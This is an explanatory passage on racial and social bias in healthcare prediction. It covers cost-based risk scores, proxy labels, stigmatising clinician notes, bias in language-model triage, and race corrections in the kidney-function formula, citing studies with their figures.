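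Cost was a flawed measure of need because it differed between equally ill people. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than care for white patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

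Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on one group and $1,500 on another, so that

cost = number of illnesses × spending per illness.

With a cut-off of $12,000, a patient in the first group qualifies with six illnesses, while a patient in the second needs eight. A more accurate cost model does not help, because it reproduces this difference more exactly. Since spending differs between equally ill patients in the two groups, a model that gave them equal scores would overestimate costs in the second group or underestimate them in the first.

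Leaving out race did not prevent this bias. The claims contained each patient's past costs and pattern of care, which presumably gave the algorithm much of the information it needed to predict lower spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of reasons for the lower spending. Distance, transport, work and child care can make it hard for poor patients to get care even when they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, mistrust or doctors' perceptions. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues do not separate race from poverty or compare patients by income, but a model that predicts cost would underestimate the needs of any group that gets less care for the same illness. Price differences can have a similar effect. Medicaid generally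 pays doctors less than private insurers do, so a model trained on costs from both could rate a Medicaid patient as less needy after identical treatment.

### Why developers chose cost

The developers had sensible reasons for predicting cost. The programme was partly meant to reduce spending, and patients with the highest future costs seemed to offer the most room for savings. Costs are also well measured and appear in every insurance claim. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer pointed out that no dataset has a variable called "get sick". Illness shows up in blood pressure, kidney function, hospital stays, prescriptions and much else, and cost reduces it to one number.

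The industry also judged the accuracy of such algorithms by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used, including this one. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models.

High cost is a weak guide to how much a patient will benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that care management does not reduce spending overall. It mainly prevents crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A patient with a large but unavoidable bill, such as one for planned surgery, may gain little from the programme.

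Illness is also an imperfect target, because the programme would ideally go to the people whose health it would improve most. Identifying them requires estimating its effect on each person. Health systems instead assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that assumption but object that cost is an unequal measure of need.

### Three labels compared

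The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model, among patients not used in training.

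| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while the models' performance differed much less. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions reduced the top group's share of total costs by 4.4 percentage points, but reduced its share of avoidable costs, the kind the programme can reduce, by only half a point. A health system that wanted only to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost almost nothing by the change. Predicting avoidable cost directly would have served that aim better still, and it also raised the share of Black patients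 compared with predicting total cost.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

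### How little doctors corrected

The score was only a screening tool, and doctors helped decide who joined. The team compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with simulated groups of the same size.

| How the programme chooses patients | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
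| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

In the second and third rows, the simulation kept the real enrolment rate at each score level. The share of Black patients was only 0.9 percentage points higher among the patients actually enrolled than among those chosen at random, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also accounted for no more of the hospital's chronic illness than the randomly chosen ones. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted illness at each score level would have nearly doubled that share.

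The comparison does not isolate doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous. Some patients may also have declined. Still, doctors' involvement did not make up for the use of cost as the label. Doctors also could not consider patients below the 55th percentile for enrolment, because the system never sent them those patients' names.

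### When a proxy label is biased

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, set out conditions for trusting a proxy, using diagrams of what causes what. Illness leads to treatment and treatment leads to cost, so cost lies downstream of need. A downstream proxy is unbiased if

P(proxy | need, group) = P(proxy | need),

so that among people with the same need, group membership makes no difference to the proxy. Cost fails this condition because race and poverty affect spending by routes that do not pass through illness.

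Other proxies contribute to the outcome, as when high blood pressure stands in for a future stroke. Such a proxy is unbiased only if people with the same blood pressure have the same chance of a stroke in every group. If one group gets worse treatment for high blood pressure, the proxy is biased even when every reading is correct.

An audit that uses an unbiased downstream proxy can reveal unfairness that nobody could measure directly. If patients with the same score differ by group on the proxy, they must also differ by group on need. Finding no gap is weaker evidence of fairness, because a noisy proxy can hide a real gap. In simulations of 10,000 patients, Mhasawade and colleagues found smaller gaps on the noisier of two unbiased proxies.

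When the proxy is biased, the audit is misleading. Under some further assumptions, which the paper leaves partly for later work, a score that is equally calibrated for both groups on the proxy must be unequally calibrated on need. Improving the audit result can therefore increase the harm. Mhasawade and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the hospital's records. They trained a model to predict cost without using race as an input. At the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who noticed only the cost gap might add race to the inputs to remove it. When they did so, costs became about equal at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

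The method requires at least one unbiased measure of need, and they treated the number of chronic conditions as one. But that number comes from diagnoses, so it may miss more illness in one group than in another.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, looked for warning signs without assuming that any one label is correct. For each label, they took the patients it marked as high-risk and estimated how many records a small neural network would need to learn to reproduce each racial group's data. A large difference between two groups suggests that the label selects different kinds of patients in each. Using 1,024 patients, they found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, and did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. This agrees with Obermeyer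 and colleagues' earlier finding that chronic conditions are the fairer label. A difference is only a warning, because two groups with equal need can have different illnesses.

### Why more inputs can make a cost model worse

Giving a model more inputs can make it worse at predicting the outcome its label stands for, even when there is enough data that the extra inputs don't hurt its predictions of the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024). Developers usually give a model every input they have because they assume extra information can only help.

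Suppose a model already uses some inputs and the developers add another. If need and label are on the same scale, the average squared error in predicting need changes by

V − 2C.

V is how much the new input spreads out the scores of patients who were identical on the old inputs. C is the covariance between the new scores and true need among those patients, which is positive if scores rise for the needier ones. When the label is need itself, C equals V and the error falls by V. When the label is a proxy, the new input lowers the error only if C is more than half of V. If the new input raises the scores of less needy patients, C is negative and the error must rise.

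Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with policing, where arrests stand in for crime. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. But they are also more likely to be arrested again, so adding the neighbourhood to the model raises the score of the person who has probably offended less.

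Access to care can work the same way. Two patients might each have cost $6,000 last year, one living near a doctor and the other two bus rides from a clinic. The second patient is probably sicker, because it takes more illness to reach the same cost when care is hard to get. But part of any year's cost is due to chance, and the first patient's costs are more likely to stay high because people with good access usually spend more. Adding distance from a clinic to the inputs therefore improves the cost prediction but lowers the second patient's score.

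Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on the artificial version of the hospital data by training two models to predict cost. The larger used 150 inputs covering demographics (including race), current health and past spending. The smaller used only the 128 inputs on current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. Because the smaller model left out all 22 other inputs at once, the experiment does not show whether removing race, age, sex or past spending accounted for most of the improvement.

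A hospital that has no better label than cost can partly remedy the problem by removing inputs that describe how much care people get and keeping those that describe illness. To do this, it must judge how each input relates to need, which it cannot do from cost data alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of patients, even one too small to train a model, and using those outcomes to decide which inputs to keep.

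### Cost-based scores since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues described the new label as a first step and began an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer, hoping to include the improvements in a future version of the algorithm. The publicity led other organisations to ask for help. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund in 2023 that his team had worked with several private and public insurers and found that all their cost-predicting algorithms for managing patient populations were biased. He expected the same kind of fix to work for these algorithms. The insurers had volunteered, so they are not a random sample.

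He also said that the algorithm in the 2019 study screened 70 million people a year, by its maker's estimate, and that the wider family of similar tools screened 150 million. Most of the organisations he dealt with had no list of the algorithms they used and nobody responsible for them.

The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) reported a better result for its own risk models. Using the 2019 study's definition of bias, it found no sign that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score. The models work from diagnoses, which would fit the finding that a cost model does less harm when it relies on illness rather than past spending. However, the firm was checking its own product and tested only two models, both on Medicare patients.

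The largest use of cost prediction today may be in paying health insurers. Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, covers more than half of beneficiaries and accounts for over $450 billion in spending a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. The government adjusts what it pays each plan by predicting members' spending from their demographics and diagnoses. The model is trained on past spending in traditional Medicare, so if a group has received too little care, the payments for its members can be too low as well.

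Comparing payments with actual spending can mislead here too. Suppose the formula pays $8,000 for people with certain diagnoses, but members of an under-served group with those diagnoses cost only $7,000. The plan appears to be overpaid by $1,000 for each of them, although treating them properly may cost the full $8,000. The research that Stanford HAI describes therefore set targets for fair spending on each racial and ethnic group and designed two algorithms to meet them.

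Medicare still uses these models. Milliman's *'Unlinking' from the past* (2026) analyses proposed and final changes for 2027, which include new weights and leaving diagnoses from audio-only telehealth visits out of risk scores. Leaving out those diagnoses could particularly affect the recorded risk of patients who have a telephone but no video connection.

Adoption figures do not measure how many care management scores still predict cost. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes such as detecting fraud and authorising treatment, but that figure does not distinguish models by what they predict. The 2019 study remains the standard example. When the civil rights organisation NAACP called for equity audits of healthcare AI in January 2026, Digital Health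 Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) opened with the study. That June, in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), Obermeyer discussed how much the industry had progressed since the study was published.

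## Clinicians' judgements in notes and decisions

Clinicians produce many of the labels and inputs that models take from health records. They decide whom to admit, how urgent a case is, whom to refer, how much pain relief to give and how to word a note. A model trained to predict these decisions reproduces any unequal treatment in them.

### Decisions as labels

Some of the models described earlier predict a decision instead of an illness. The Johns Hopkins triage tool predicts admission, as do the emergency models that Siddappa and colleagues updated with laboratory results. Decisions are convenient labels because every visit has one, and they usually reflect how ill the patient is. But a doctor may also admit someone who has nowhere safe to recover, or discharge someone who is worried about the bill.

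Write d = 1 when a clinician gives a treatment. The trained model estimates

P(d = 1 | inputs),

the chance that a clinician at that hospital would treat such a patient. The hospital wants to know whether the patient needs treatment, and the answers differ if clinicians treat equally needy groups at different rates.

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that Black patients with acute pain in emergency departments are about 30% less likely than white patients to be prescribed pain relief. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients have the same painful injury, and doctors prescribe pain relief to 80 of the white patients and 56 of the Black patients. A model trained on these decisions will learn the difference if it can tell the groups apart. If the hospital then prompts doctors to consider pain relief whenever the predicted chance of treatment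 is above 60%, it will prompt them only for the white patients.

Pain has no objective marker, so no blood test can later correct the label a clinician records. The clinician has to interpret what the patient says and does, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that race affects this interpretation. In one experiment, half of the white medical trainees held mistaken ideas about how Black and white bodies differ, and these trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower.

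### How clinicians describe patients

Notes contain judgements too, and models increasingly use notes as inputs. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, studied 40,113 admission-style notes on 18,459 patients at a medical centre in Chicago. They chose 15 descriptors, such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused", and sorted 6,818 sentences by hand according to whether the word described the patient negatively, positively or not at all, as in "non-compliant balloon". They trained a classifier on these sentences and applied it to all the notes.

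About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. After adjustment for age, insurance, illness and other factors, the odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 2.66 times as high for patients on Medicaid as for those with private insurance. Black patients had 5.6 more negative notes per 100 patients than white patients.

The classifier's output does not show whether a description was fair. Some patients do refuse treatment, but Sun and colleagues point out that "noncompliant" may also describe someone who couldn't afford the medicine, and a model cannot distinguish these cases from the word alone.

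Clinicians can also express doubt about what a patient tells them. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for such doubt in 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients, written between 2016 and 2023 at a health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. Words such as "claims" and "insists", or a mention of malingering, could signal doubt about a patient's honesty. Phrases such as "poor historian" signalled doubt about a patient's ability to give an accurate account, and "good historian" signalled confidence in it. The table gives the adjusted odds of each kind of language compared with notes about white patients, where 1 means no difference.

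| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the patient's honesty | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Doubts the patient's ability to give an account | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Either kind of doubt | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Supports the patient's account | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Fewer than 1% of notes contained either kind of doubt, so these words can directly affect a model's predictions for only a small share of patients. Beach and colleagues regard them as part of a larger pattern, because their count left out subtler signals, such as quotation marks around a patient's words. The odds of doubt were 1.55 times as high for Black patients before any adjustment, and 1.29 times as high after adjustments that included diagnoses of mental illness and substance use, which are partly clinicians' judgements themselves.

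Such language also varies with patients' diagnoses and insurance. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, found that the odds of a negative descriptor were 2.46 times as high for patients with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, as for Black patients without it. The odds were similar for patients with sickle cell disease and those with opioid use disorder, which suggests that clinicians were reacting largely to opioid use. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found that negative descriptors in maternity notes were more common for patients who had public insurance or paid for their own care. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* reports more stigmatising language about Black patients, but also more language that respected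 their autonomy.

A clinician's wording can be carried into later notes. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. They also describe an experiment in which clinicians read a made-up chart note with or without stigmatising language. Those who read the stigmatising version thought worse of the patient and chose less aggressive pain treatment. A stigmatising phrase can therefore affect a later treatment decision, which may then become a label in a model's training data.

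### Race in notes without racial terms

Deleting mentions of race from the notes does not prevent a model from using race. Adam and colleagues studied nursing notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at Columbia University's medical centre, all recorded as Black or white. They removed words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and at Columbia also the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals. Models trained on the remaining text could still tell Black from white patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia. After the researchers removed the 25 words that best indicated each race, the AUROC in Boston was still 0.73.

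Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and hypertension. Others suggest differences in care or attitude. The words "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" indicated a white patient. Nurses should record these signs in everyone, so staff may be missing skin damage on dark skin. At Columbia, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. In several cases, adding a kind remark about the family, such as "loving and caring", changed a model's prediction from Black to white.

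The researchers also showed ten redacted notes to each of 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing. This is weak evidence that machines outperform people, because the researchers had chosen four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided. The model would therefore have done no better than chance on the same ten notes. But the result does suggest that a doctor reviewing a model's inputs would not notice that they reveal race.

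To test how this affects treatment recommendations, Adam and colleagues combined the real Boston notes with an invented treatment decision. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults and randomly labelled half of them as having a condition that called for treatment. They then labelled a larger share of the eligible white patients as treated, for example 80% compared with 70% of the eligible Black patients. Finally, they trained a model on the redacted notes and the condition to predict who had been treated.

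The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in its recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. The gap shrank, probably because the model could infer race only imperfectly. The notes in this study contained no real information about treatment apart from clues to race, which makes the cause clear but the setting artificial. Real notes also contain medical reasons for treatment, so the share of a gap that remains after redaction could be larger or smaller. Models can also partly infer race from vital signs, so removing the notes would not completely stop them from inferring it.

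### Where a language model's bias can come from

Hospitals now also use large language models, which learn to predict words from vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a patient's record. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that in emergency triage these models handled missing data and changes in the kind of patient better than conventional machine learning did.

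Unequal treatment can enter a language model's answers through general training text such as books and websites, through clinical records used in further training, or through the wording of the note it is given. Changing a patient's race in a test case shows whether the answer depends on race, but not which training text was responsible. To find that out, researchers need to compare the model with its training text.

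*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a language model trained first on general text and then on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted one of eight combinations of race and sex, and measured the probability the model assigned to certain words in a blank. There were 32 statistically significant differences from the result for a white man, and 21 of them were in the opposite direction to the words' actual frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability in sentences about a Black woman than in the same sentences about a white man.

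Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model rather than in the notes. The evidence is suggestive at best. Coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 11 about one time in nine, although the 12 to 3 split for Black patients is harder to attribute to chance. A mismatch with the notes also doesn't show that the bias arose inside the model, because ClinicalBERT had already learned associations from general text.

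### Emergency cases that differ by one word

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five language models with downloadable weights on 120 real emergency cases. They turned each record into a short description and changed one word, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". The models assigned a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent) and decided on tests, admission, pain relief and referral to mental health services.

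The table shows what happened before any discussion between copies of a model. Each model's results cover 1,440 pairs of answers.

| Model | Pairs with different triage levels | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some answers would change even if race had no effect. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs when researchers reran an identical prompt. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence by themselves that race had an effect. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, since random changes should favour each version about equally often. But the 1,440 pairs are repeated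 answers to the same 120 cases, so a few cases could account for many of the changes.

Wang and colleagues tested whether several copies of a model correct each other's mistakes, as developers often assume. They formed teams of five copies that answered separately, saw some or all of the other copies' answers over two rounds, and passed their conclusions to a final step that made the decision. Five models, four patterns of communication and three runs of each combination gave 60 results. The average triage level was more urgent for the Black version in 57 of them and equal in the other three.

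In one case, a man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies put the white version at level 3, while three of the five put the Black version at level 2. After one round of discussion, the other two copies had also switched to level 2 for the Black version, while the white version's rating ended at level 3.

The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, which is equivalent to moving two to seven of every 100 Black patients up by one level. The models' typical error, measured against the triage level in the hospital's record, was at least ten times larger. That error was almost the same for both versions, but the recorded level is a judgement by hospital staff, so similar agreement with it does not show that the models treated the groups fairly.

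Wang and colleagues argue against seeing more urgent triage as compensation for the undertreatment that Black patients often face, because it makes care depend on a label instead of on need and uses up limited emergency capacity. Doctors also tend to undertreat Black patients' pain, so the models probably did not simply copy doctors' habits. One possible source of the bias is general text that associates being Black with being ill. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, two models wrote 36,000 patient descriptions covering 18 conditions. Compared with American disease statistics, both over-represented Black patients, by a median of 44% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. This would fit the triage results, but neither study traced the bias to particular training texts.

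### Instructions and explanations that did not help

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. Instructing the final step to ignore race, or deleting the word for race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a triage level, because the levels the copies had assigned earlier already reflected race. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and communication pattern.

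Giving each copy a different version of the patient worked better. When every copy was shown all the others' answers, the difference between the copies given the Black and white versions fell by 67% to 94%. When each copy was shown only the previous one's answer, the difference grew in three of the five models. Removing race from the description before any copy read it was simpler. This eliminated the gap, because the inserted word was the only difference between the versions, and left accuracy almost unchanged. Real notes, however, contain many other clues to race, as Adam and colleagues showed.

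Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. In a further run, the researchers asked two models to explain their decisions. Of 720 pairs of team decisions, 62 differed in triage level, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race.

### Income, housing and insurance

A larger experiment by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) covered income and housing as well as race. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

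The bias for Black patients was in the same direction as in the later triage results. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that mental health assessments were six to seven times as frequent for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o. The experiment shows that an explicit social label can change a model's answer, but not how often records contain such labels or where the models learned to respond to them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

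Other studies differ on which labels matter. Young and Matthews summarise a 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that used patients' outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance all affected their answers. One, Qwen, more often suggested transferring uninsured patients.

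### Pain treatment by language models

If language models had learned doctors' treatment habits, this would probably show in their recommendations for treating pain. In an older test on 50 pain cases written by a clinician, GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended treatment differently for different combinations of race and sex. In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported results for 17 newer models, run in 24 configurations, on the same cases and six new ones. They stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name, and compared each answer with the one for a white man.

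None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in pain rating was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant under a looser correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients. The evidence on opioids is less conclusive, because the part of the study with only six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

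Answers varied far more between models than by the patient's race. The white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. A hospital's choice of model could therefore change pain treatment more than the patient's race.

These cases did not vary how clinicians write about patients, which is where Sun and colleagues and Beach and colleagues found racial differences. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), by a team that includes Beach, tests the effect of such wording directly. The researchers wrote neutral notes, added between 1 and 21 stigmatising phrases, and asked language models to make decisions such as whether to increase pain relief for a patient with sickle cell disease. According to Young and Matthews' summary, the models chose less aggressive treatment as the number of phrases rose, and a single sentence could be enough to change the decision.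 A model that ignores the word "Black" could therefore still undertreat Black patients if their notes contain more of these phrases. The experiment used constructed notes, and such phrases are much rarer in real ones.

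## Race as an input to the model

Developers who worry that a model will treat racial groups differently often leave race out of its inputs, but this does not make the model fair. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was unfair even though it did not use race, and Adam and colleagues' models could infer race from notes that contained no racial terms. Other developers include race, and some older medical formulas adjust a patient's result for race. Whether including race helps or harms a group depends largely on what the model predicts and on why the groups differ.

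### Race from four vital signs

Even basic bedside measurements carry information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) started with 10,763 intensive-care stays from a database of American hospitals and matched patients from different groups by age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness. They then trained models to predict recorded race or ethnicity from only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation.

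The AUROC was 0.74 for telling Black from white patients, 0.74 for Hispanic from Black, and 0.67 for Hispanic from white. Matching Black and white patients on exact age did not lower the AUROC (0.78).

Much of the information about race came from the pulse oximeter. With oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate as inputs, a model distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.72. This fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements from an arterial line. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for white patients, although their arterial measurements were almost identical. Blood pressure was somewhat predictive of race whether staff measured it with an arm cuff (0.64) or an arterial line (0.63). How often staff took the measurements was only slightly predictive (0.57).

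Vital signs alone are a poor guide to any one person's race. The model identified race correctly for about two patients in three, compared with one in two by chance, and did no better than chance among patients with heart failure. The matched groups were also small, with 844 patients each in the largest comparison. But a hospital model may use hundreds of inputs, including postcode, insurance and past costs, and each can add information about race. Medical images also contain information about race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites models that predict it accurately from chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds in which people can see no sign of race.

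A linear model shows what happens when developers remove race. Suppose that with race included, the best-fitting score is

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c·r,

where r is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients. If the developers drop r and refit the model by least squares, the weight on the first input becomes

b₁ + c·d₁,

where d₁ is the weight that the same input would get in a linear model that predicts r from the other inputs. If c is negative, because the records show less spending on Black patients, any input that suggests a patient is Black now lowers the score. The model keeps the part of the racial difference that its other inputs can predict and loses the rest. Removing race therefore changes little when the other inputs predict it well.

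### Adding race to an admission model

The reverse experiment adds race to a model that works without it. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, did this with 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. They trained two neural networks to predict admission from triage information, such as age, vital signs, urgency and the main complaint. Only one also received race. They gave both networks the same starting weights and batches of patients, and repeated the training 50 times, so that chance differences in training would average out.

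Adding race barely changed the model's overall performance. The AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, and both models classified 76.8% of visits correctly. The effect on individual groups was much larger. The table shows, for each group, the share the hospital admitted, the average change in predicted probability when race was added, and each model's sensitivity in identifying admitted patients.

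| | Admitted | Change in predicted probability (points) | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 | 58.4% | 55.2% |

In the 112,864 visits the researchers held out for testing, adding race made the model miss about 730 more admissions of Black patients and 230 more of Hispanic patients, but catch about 210 more of white patients. Overall accuracy stayed the same because adding race also reduced false alarms, by about 770 among Black patients.

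The small number of minority patients does not explain the shifts. When the researchers duplicated randomly chosen patients until every group was as large as the white group, race still raised predictions for white patients (by 3.2 points) and lowered them for Black patients (by 1.5 points) and Hispanic patients (by 3.0 points). When they gave the trained model shuffled race labels, the shifts almost disappeared.

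The result is hard to judge because clinicians decide whom to admit. If Black and Hispanic patients more often come to the emergency department with minor problems because they have no regular doctor, lower predictions for them may be right. If staff admit them less often than equally ill white patients, including race helps the model reproduce that pattern. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Licoppe and colleagues note that the records contain incomplete information on insurance and almost none on other social factors. Some patients also had visits in both the training data and the data used to check the model. Leaving race out narrowed the gap, but the model still identified a much smaller share of admitted Black patients than of admitted white patients.

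### The kidney formula and its replacement

Some formulas contain a *race correction*, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The best-known example concerned kidney function. Doctors usually estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, a figure called eGFR, from the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, and a high level usually means the kidneys are working poorly.

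Studies in the 1990s found higher creatinine in Black participants, and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, which calls the idea a stereotype. One formula, MDRD, raised Black patients' results by 21.2%, as *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* describes. Its successor, the CKD-EPI formula of 2009, multiplied them by 1.159. In 2021 the formula's developers refitted it without race. For a man whose creatinine, Cr, is above 0.9 mg/dL, the two versions are

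2009: eGFR = 141 × (Cr / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (Cr / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

A Black man and a white man, both 60, each have a creatinine of 3.4 mg/dL. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR is 20 or less.

| | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 21.5 | 18.5 |
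| 2021 formula | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Under the old formula, only the white man qualified. Under the new one, both men do, but the white man's estimated kidney function is slightly higher than before because refitting put the new result between the two old ones. Deleting the 1.159 multiplier without refitting would have given both men 18.5, and *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that this underestimates Black adults' kidney function more than refitting does.

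*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* found that the change moved more than 5 million American adults to a different disease stage. The share with an eGFR below 60, a common threshold for kidney disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black people and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among everyone else. In the US Military Health System, *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found that the number of Black adults with an eGFR below 20 rose by 32.6%, while the number of other adults fell by 28.4%. Some non-Black patients will therefore reach the transplant waiting list later.

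Removing the race coefficient from estimates of kidney function does not always change treatment much. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that it had little effect on eligibility and doses for diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients.

### Giving back time on the transplant list

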